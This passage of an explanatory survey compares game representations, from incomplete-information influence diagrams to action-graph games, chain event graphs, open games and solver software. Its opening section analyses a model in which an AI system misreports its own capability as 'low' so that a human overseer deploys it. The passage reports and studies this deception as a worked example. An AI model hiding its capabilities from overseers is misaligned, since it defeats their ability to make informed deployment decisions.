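A player in one of these models may not know which diagram is correct. If a player observes the same values and has the same options in two decision contexts from different diagrams, the player can't tell them apart, so a policy must treat them alike. A player's subjective expected utility is the average of the expected utilities in all the subjective MAIDs, weighted by the player's own beliefs about them.

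Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their models are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information and no common prior. The proof uses Hammond and colleagues' procedures for single games to convert each subjective MAID into a tree, or each tree into a MAID, and keeps the beliefs unchanged. If a player can't tell apart information sets in different trees, the proof merges them. Policies then correspond to strategies with the same subjective expected utility, apart from differences in contexts that the player thinks cannot arise, so the two forms have the same Nash equilibria. The result covers only the stage at which the players already hold their beliefs, because without a common prior there is no earlier lottery to represent.

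A Nash equilibrium exists if the model is finite and every player has perfect recall. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) proves existence for a wider class of games, under a condition called absolute continuity of beliefs.

Foxabbott and colleagues then argue against using Nash equilibrium here. The human's policy covers four contexts in the real game, one for each combination of capability and report, and two in the game the AI believes in, one for each report. The human is certain that the last two will never arise, so any rule for them is a best response, including deploying at random. If the human deploys at random there, the AI expects a payoff of 0 from either report, so always reporting "low" is a best response and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

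But the AI thinks that the human believes in S_A, and in that game a rational human would respond to an AI that always reports "low" by deploying it. The equilibrium therefore requires the AI to expect behaviour that is irrational given the AI's own beliefs. Worse, every reporting policy is a best response to a human who deploys at random, so Nash equilibrium does not restrict the AI's policy at all. This is the weakness we saw earlier at points that play never reaches, because the human believes that play never reaches any part of the game the AI believes in.

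### Best responses from the bottom up

Their alternative limits the depth of the beliefs. A depth-0 subjective MAID for a player fixes everyone else's policy, which leaves that player with an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, the players' beliefs are about subjective MAIDs of depth k − 1 or less. To solve the model, we find the best policies at depth 0, write them into the diagrams one level up in place of the beliefs that produced them, and repeat until the real game has a policy for every player.

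For the evaluation, Foxabbott and colleagues use depth 3 and assume that the AI thinks the human expects honest reports.

1. In the AI's picture, the human expects a true report, and so deploys the system after "low" and rejects it after "high".
2. The AI expects this and always reports "low".
3. The real human, who knows how the AI reasons, sees the capability and deploys the system only if the report is true.

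The system is deployed when its capability is low, which happens 90% of the time. The AI expected a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while the human gets 0.9. With an honest AI, both would get 1.

The method also assumes "open-mindedness", meaning that for each context players might meet, they give positive probability to some diagram containing it. Otherwise a player could face a situation for which they had no beliefs to reason from.

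Foxabbott and colleagues state that the solution respects common knowledge of rationality, but this is too strong for a finite model. At the lowest level of the model, the imagined human does not treat the AI as rational and assumes its reports are honest. The solution depends on that assumption. If the AI instead thought that the human expected random reports, the human's best response in step 1 would be to deploy after either report, for an expected payoff of 0.4. The AI would then be indifferent between honesty and hiding, so step 2 would have no definite result.

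The overall model is a set of graphs with beliefs attached, rather than a single graph. The s-reachability test still works inside each subjective MAID, but it cannot show whether a decision in one MAID relies on a decision rule in another.

### What the analyst has to supply

| Approach | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAID with types | One joint distribution over types that every player accepts | Equilibrium for all players |
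| Network of influence diagrams | A diagram for each mental model, and each player's probabilities for who uses which | Equilibrium over the whole network, with best and actual rules |
| Interactive influence diagram | One player's candidate models of the other, nested to a chosen depth, with fixed behaviour at the bottom | Best policy for that player |
| Adversarial risk analysis | One side's own problem, and distributions over the opponent's payoffs and beliefs | Best choice for that side |
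| Incomplete-information MAID | The true game, and every player's beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs | Nash equilibrium, or best responses from the bottom up |

Without a common prior, the analyst has to specify more numbers. For three firms with five possible types each, a common prior has at most 5³ − 1 = 124 free numbers. If each of the 15 types has its own beliefs about the other two firms, the analyst needs 15 × 24 = 360. Nested models also grow quickly: if each player considers three versions of the other, four levels of nesting produce 3⁴ = 81 diagrams at the bottom.

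Some of these numbers are also much harder to obtain than others. A defender can usually estimate its own losses and reasonably guess what an attacker wants. An incomplete-information MAID requires an estimate of what the AI thinks the human believes. It also requires a "true" game, which in practice is the analyst's own opinion of the situation. Foxabbott and colleagues accept this reading in a footnote.

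## Which other representations of games compete with the diagram?

A MAID wastes space when many players affect one another and when a game branches unevenly. Several other representations reduce one kind of waste or the other. Settable systems are instead meant for answering causal questions about interacting agents, and open games for building large games out of small ones.

### Six drivers and two roads

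Six drivers choose at the same moment between a main road and a back road. Each cares only about travel time, which depends on how many drivers take the same road.

| Drivers on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, minutes | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| Back road, minutes | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 35 |

If three drivers take each road, nobody wants to switch, because a driver who left the main road would need 26 minutes instead of 15, and one who left the back road would need 25 instead of 23. Under any other split, at least one driver would want to switch, so the game has 20 Nash equilibria without randomisation, which differ only in who takes which road.

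The MAID has a decision node and a utility node for each driver. It has no information arcs, because no driver sees another's choice. Every utility node has all six decisions as parents, because any driver might be on the same road. Each utility table therefore has 2⁶ = 64 rows. The six tables have 384 entries in total, and every entry is one of the twelve numbers above.

Helper nodes reduce the waste, as they did for the council vote. A chain of five nodes can count the drivers on the main road, so each utility node needs only two parents, the driver's own choice and the total. The chain has 40 rows and the utility nodes have 84, for a total of 124. If each extra car always added the same delay, the modeller could instead give each driver a small utility node for every other driver who might delay them, for a total of 120 rows.

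### Drawing who affects whom

Kearns, Littman and Singh's *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001) represents a game by a graph with one point per player. A line joins two players if one can affect the other's payoff, and each player's payoff table covers only that player and their neighbours. Suppose six shopkeepers around a pond each choose between two prices and compete only with the shops on either side. Each table then has 2³ = 8 entries, so the game needs 48 entries instead of 384. In the drivers' game, everyone affects everyone else, so the graph joins every pair and the game still needs 384 entries.

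These graphical games cover a single round of simultaneous moves, so they cannot show what a player observes. They are also no smaller than a MAID, which needs the same 48 entries for the shopkeepers. Their advantage is a special algorithm for graphs without loops, such as a row of shops along a street.

1. Pick one player as the root of the graph.
2. Start with the players at the far ends. For each one, make a table that marks, for every strategy of the next player towards the root, which of the end player's own strategies are best responses.
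3. Move towards the root. For each player, mark the pairs of strategies, one for that player and one for the next, that fit together with some equilibrium among the players already covered.
4. At the root, pick a strategy that fits all the incoming tables, then work back outwards and read off a matching strategy for everyone else.

A strategy here is a probability, so a complete table would have infinitely many entries. In one version of the algorithm, players can use only multiples of a small number τ as probabilities, so a table has about 1/τ² entries. Kearns and colleagues prove that this version finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the guarantee is loose. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, rounding changes the payoff of a player with three neighbours by at most 256τ. Limiting this change to 0.1 requires a τ of 1/2,560 and tables of about 6.6 million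 entries. A second version finds every equilibrium exactly but takes exponential time.

Game networks are closer to MAIDs, and the two appeared at about the same time. *Game Networks* (La Mura, 2000) uses arrows as a MAID does, including information arcs. Instead of utility nodes, each player has a set of undirected lines joining variables that jointly affect that player's payoff. The modeller enters ratios instead of payoffs. These measure how many times better the outcome becomes when a variable moves away from a reference value.

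In La Mura's example, player 1 is strong or weak, knows which, and orders beer or quiche in a pub. Player 2, a bully, sees the order but not the type and decides whether to start a fight. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. The game tree has eight leaves and so 16 payoffs, whereas the network needs eight numbers. This comparison slightly favors the network, because its eight numbers appear to be ratios to one reference outcome. The tree has 14 numbers when counted the same way.

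A MAID's utility nodes suit payoffs that add up, while a network that uses ratios suits payoffs that multiply. Suppose a strong player gets 4 for beer and 3 for quiche in peace, and 2 for beer and 1 for quiche in a fight. Beer is worth 1 more than quiche either way, so a MAID can use separate utility nodes for the meal and the fight. But choosing beer over quiche multiplies the payoff by 4/3 in peace and by 2 in a fight, so the network that uses ratios needs an extra line joining the meal to the fight. Adding a constant to every payoff does not remove the need for this line. Payoffs that accumulate over time, which are common in games with several rounds, therefore fit a MAID better.

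### Counting players instead of naming them

An action-graph game has a node for each action instead of each player. *Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, 2011) describes the players as each placing an identical token on a node at the same time. A player's payoff depends on the node they chose and on the number of tokens on each node with an arc into that node. The drivers' game has two nodes, one per road, each with an arc to itself. Its payoffs are the twelve numbers in the table of travel times.

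| Numbers to store | Plain MAID | MAID with counting nodes | Action-graph game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 drivers | 384 | 124 | 12 |
| 20 drivers | 20,971,520 | 1,258 | 40 |

In general, with n players, A actions and at most I arcs into any node, the number of payoffs is at most

A × (n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)! × I!)

For the drivers, this is 2 × 6! / (5! × 1!) = 12. If I stays fixed, the number grows only polynomially with the number of players. Missing arcs also show which actions are too far apart to affect each other's payoffs. For example, Jiang and colleagues model ice cream and strawberry sellers who choose among four places on a beach, and a seller's payoff depends only on the sellers in the same place or next to it.

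The reduction in payoffs shrinks as the players become less alike. If two of the six drivers value each minute more than the others do, they need their own copies of both nodes, and the game has 44 payoffs. If all six value time differently, the game has twelve nodes and 384 payoffs, as many as the MAID has. An action-graph game never has more payoffs than the full payoff table, although it also has to store the graph.

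Counting also speeds up calculation. Suppose the other five drivers each toss a coin to choose a road, and the sixth wants to know how long the main road will take. A direct calculation adds all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of their choices. The faster method brings in the other drivers one at a time and updates the probability of each possible number on the main road, so it ends with six cases. The main road takes 22.8 minutes on average and the back road 25. With 20 drivers, the direct sum has 524,288 terms, while the faster method ends with 20.

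The largest game that Jiang and colleagues solved had 20 players with 13 actions each. Finding a Nash equilibrium took 14.3 minutes. The game's full payoff table would have 20 × 13²⁰ entries, about 3.8 × 10²³.

Economists had already used counts in congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. A player in a congestion game picks a set of resources, such as stretches of road, and receives a payoff from each that depends only on how many players use it. Every congestion game has an equilibrium without randomisation, so congestion games cannot represent Ana and Ben's coin game with closed hands, which has no such equilibrium. Action-graph games, by contrast, can represent any game with simultaneous moves.

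### Drivers who arrive in waves

Action-graph games do not represent what players observe, because everyone moves at once. Jiang and colleagues add observations in temporal action-graph games, where play runs over several steps and the counts of players choosing each action accumulate. For each decision, the game specifies which counts, earlier decisions and chance events the player observes beforehand.

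In one example, 20 cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes in four waves of five. Drivers see how many cars from earlier waves are in each lane, and a driver's delay grows with the number of cars that have chosen the same lane. The game needs one list of at most 20 payoffs for each lane and wave, or at most 240 numbers in total. In a direct MAID, the payoff table of a single driver in the last wave has 3²⁰ rows, about 3.5 billion.

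The direct MAID would also give the drivers too much information. With arcs from the 15 earlier decisions, a driver in the last wave would know which lane each earlier driver had chosen, which makes about 14 million decision contexts. In the game, the driver sees only the total for each of the three lanes, and these totals can take 136 combinations of values. To represent this, the MAID needs helper nodes for the totals.

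A temporal game can also represent information that depends on what others do. In a version of the beach game that lasts several days, sellers know only about earlier stands in the place where they live or next to it. The modeller includes the counts for those places in each seller's observations, and stands further away don't affect those counts. A MAID would again need helper nodes to represent this.

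Any MAID can be converted to a temporal action-graph game of the same size. A temporal game can also be converted to a MAID that is at most polynomially larger, if the modeller uses chains of counting nodes, so drawing the MAID this way removes most of the difference in size. But the temporal form also helps the solver. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of calculating expected utility for 100 random sets of strategies in tollbooth games with three lanes and five cars per wave.

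| Method | Longest game it could handle |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, no counting nodes | 1 wave |
| Standard algorithm, with counting nodes | 5 waves |
| New algorithm that works through the waves in order | At least 20 waves |

The new algorithm took 1,279 seconds for 14 waves, about as long as the standard algorithm with counting nodes took for five waves. The computers had only 2 GB of memory, so today's limits would be higher. The experiment measured only the time to score given strategies, which is one step in finding an equilibrium.

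### Merging the branches of a tree

A chain event graph can help with games whose branches lead to quite different continuations, where counting does not. It starts from the game tree and joins the parts that repeat. Thwaites and Smith (2017), in *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games*, illustrate this with a prospector who can either test a site for oil or let a rival do it for a fee. A good result is equally likely either way. The prospector loses the site if the rival gets a good result, but gets it back after a bad one and can then drill or sell on the same terms as after a bad result of their own.

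The test result appears at two points in the tree. They are in the same "stage" because the next step has the same probabilities at both, even though the game continues differently afterwards. The two points that follow a bad result are in the same "position" because everything that can still happen is the same at both. The graph merges points in the same position and gives points in the same stage the same colour.

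Thwaites and Smith apply this to a game between the operator of a website that radicalises vulnerable people and a government department. The game has eight events and decisions, each with two possible outcomes, so the tree has 256 leaves and 255 other points. They simplify the tree by working backwards from the end, merging decision points with identical continuations and deleting any point whose branches all lead to the same place. If a radical group breaks off contact with the operator, the later moves don't affect the payoffs, so that part of the graph reduces to a single payoff. Two early chance events are also irrelevant. The final graph has 14 points and three payoffs.

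A MAID of the simplified game has about as few nodes as the chain event graph, but its graph does not show that the later moves matter only if the group stays in contact. The chain event graph shows this because the branch where contact is broken ends at that point.

Merging points differs from putting them in an information set, because the player may be able to tell merged points apart but has no reason to. In the website game, both sides see all the earlier moves that matter to their choices, so backward induction solves the game. In the coin game with closed hands, Ben's two points would stay separate because they have different continuations, so the graph would need information sets as well.

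The method assumes that both sides know the structure of the graph but not each other's payoffs. The operator uses estimates of the department's payoffs, and the department may end up with a different simplified graph. The method therefore advises one side, as adversarial risk analysis does.

### Systems of responses

White and Chalak (2009) wrote *Settable Systems* to make causal models usable in economics. In Judea Pearl's causal models, each variable inside the model is a function of other variables, and the equations must have exactly one solution for every setting of the background conditions. Games often break this rule. For example, if two people each copy the other, any action they both take is a solution.

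A settable system divides the variables into blocks and specifies how each block responds when someone sets everything outside it to arbitrary values. Take the two firms whose price is 12 minus their total output. If each firm is its own block, a firm responds to a rival's output q by producing (12 − q)/2, so it produces 3 if someone sets the rival's output to 6. If both firms are in one block, they respond together by each producing the equilibrium output of 4. With one firm per block, a firm's response to its rival is defined even if the game has several equilibria or none. The framework also allows infinitely many agents.

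Settable systems are not designed to save space, and a response function does not show what a player knows. A firm's best response is the same whether it has seen its rival's output or only predicted it, although the two games have different equilibria. White and Chalak present causal reasoning about several agents as an advantage over MAIDs. That advantage has shrunk since the development of causal games, which can be used to answer many of the same questions within a diagram.

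### Building games from parts

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, treat a game as something to assemble from pieces. They call a piece an open game, because it leaves open what comes before and after it. It consists of:

- a set of strategies;
- a play function, which gives the move for each strategy and observation;
- a coplay function, which works out what the piece hands back to the earlier pieces once its own payoff is known;
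- a best-response relation, which shows which strategies are best in a given context.

A context is an observation together with a function that gives the payoff for each possible move. It stands in for the rest of the game, however complicated. In the coin game with open hands, Ana's decision and Ben's are two pieces in sequence. If Ben plans to say what he sees, Ana's context gives −1 for her left hand and −3 for her right, so she uses the left. Ben's context is then the observation "left", with a payoff of 1 for saying "left" and 0 for saying "right". The best-response relation depends only on what he does after that observation, so the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which can include a bad plan for an observation that never occurs.

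In *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, Hedges, Shprits and colleagues (2016) draw such games as boxes joined by wires. Observations and moves run from left to right, and payoffs run from right to left. A wire from Ana's move to Ben's box means he sees it, so wires represent information much as arcs do in a MAID. With closed hands, no wire joins the two boxes.

Open games let a modeller reuse a piece in many games, but combining the equilibria of the pieces doesn't necessarily give the equilibria of the whole game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best to defect, although the two would cooperate if they chose as one person. Ghani and colleagues deal with this by checking every piece against its context in the assembled game. They suggest that open games could make very large economic models practical. The first version of the theory covered only strategies without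 randomisation, so it finds no equilibrium in the coin game with closed hands. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), researchers have since extended it to more general settings, including games with private types.

### Software

Gambit, the program that Koller and Milch used for their road game, is still under active development. Its *Install* page lists version 17.0.0-beta.1, from 8 September 2026, as the current release. Gambit accepts game trees, payoff tables, and action-graph games with or without private types. Since August 2026, it has read the numbers in action-graph files exactly. It has no separate format for graphical games, but a modeller can enter one as an action-graph game without losing its compactness. Gambit lists no format for MAIDs, game networks, temporal action-graph games or open games.

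The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page describes its free Python library for MAIDs. The library draws diagrams, finds subgames and calculates equilibria with and without randomisation. For randomised equilibria, it converts the diagram into a game tree and passes the tree to Gambit, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*. GitPedia's *Pycid* page dates the latest release, 0.8.2, to 19 September 2023. In August and September 2026, Gambit's developers removed the Python classes for players, nodes and information sets, so PyCID probably needs an older version of Gambit.

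The Python package *cegpy* fits chain event graphs to data and updates their probabilities (Walley, Shenvi and colleagues, 2022). These functions are useful for estimating the probabilities of chance events in a game, but they do not find equilibria. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own MATLAB program for temporal action-graph games.

### When to use a tree and when to use something else

For a short game that branches unevenly, the game tree is often still the best choice. The ten-move centipede game, for example, can be drawn as a tree without dummy values or helper nodes. Information sets can represent hidden moves, and Gambit accepts game trees directly. PyCID and the divide-and-conquer algorithm both convert a MAID, or parts of it, back into trees to solve it. A more compact representation is worth using when the tree is too large to write down or obscures something the modeller wants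 to see.

| Kind of problem | Suitable representation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short game with uneven branches | Game tree | No padding, and solvers accept it directly |
| Longer game in which each player sees little and cares about few variables | MAID | Small tables, and the graph shows which decisions to solve first |
| One round, with each player affected by a few neighbours | Graphical game or MAID | Small tables, and a special algorithm if the graph has no loops |
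| Payoffs that multiply instead of adding up | Game network | Stores ratios instead of payoffs |
| One round with many interchangeable players | Action-graph game | Stores one payoff per count |
| Several rounds with many interchangeable players who see only totals | Temporal action-graph game | Observed counts are part of the representation |
| Uneven game with visible moves and many repeated continuations | Chain event graph | Merges what repeats and keeps the unevenness |
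| Causal questions about agents whose equations have several solutions or none | Settable system | Each block has its own response |
| Large game made of recurring parts | Open game | The modeller can reuse the parts |
| Moves without a fixed order | Game in product form | Describes information without reference to time |
| Players with different views of the game | Network of influence diagrams or incomplete-information MAID | Has a separate diagram for each view |
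| Uneven problem with one decision maker | Sequential influence diagram or decision analysis network | Attaches conditions to events and their order |
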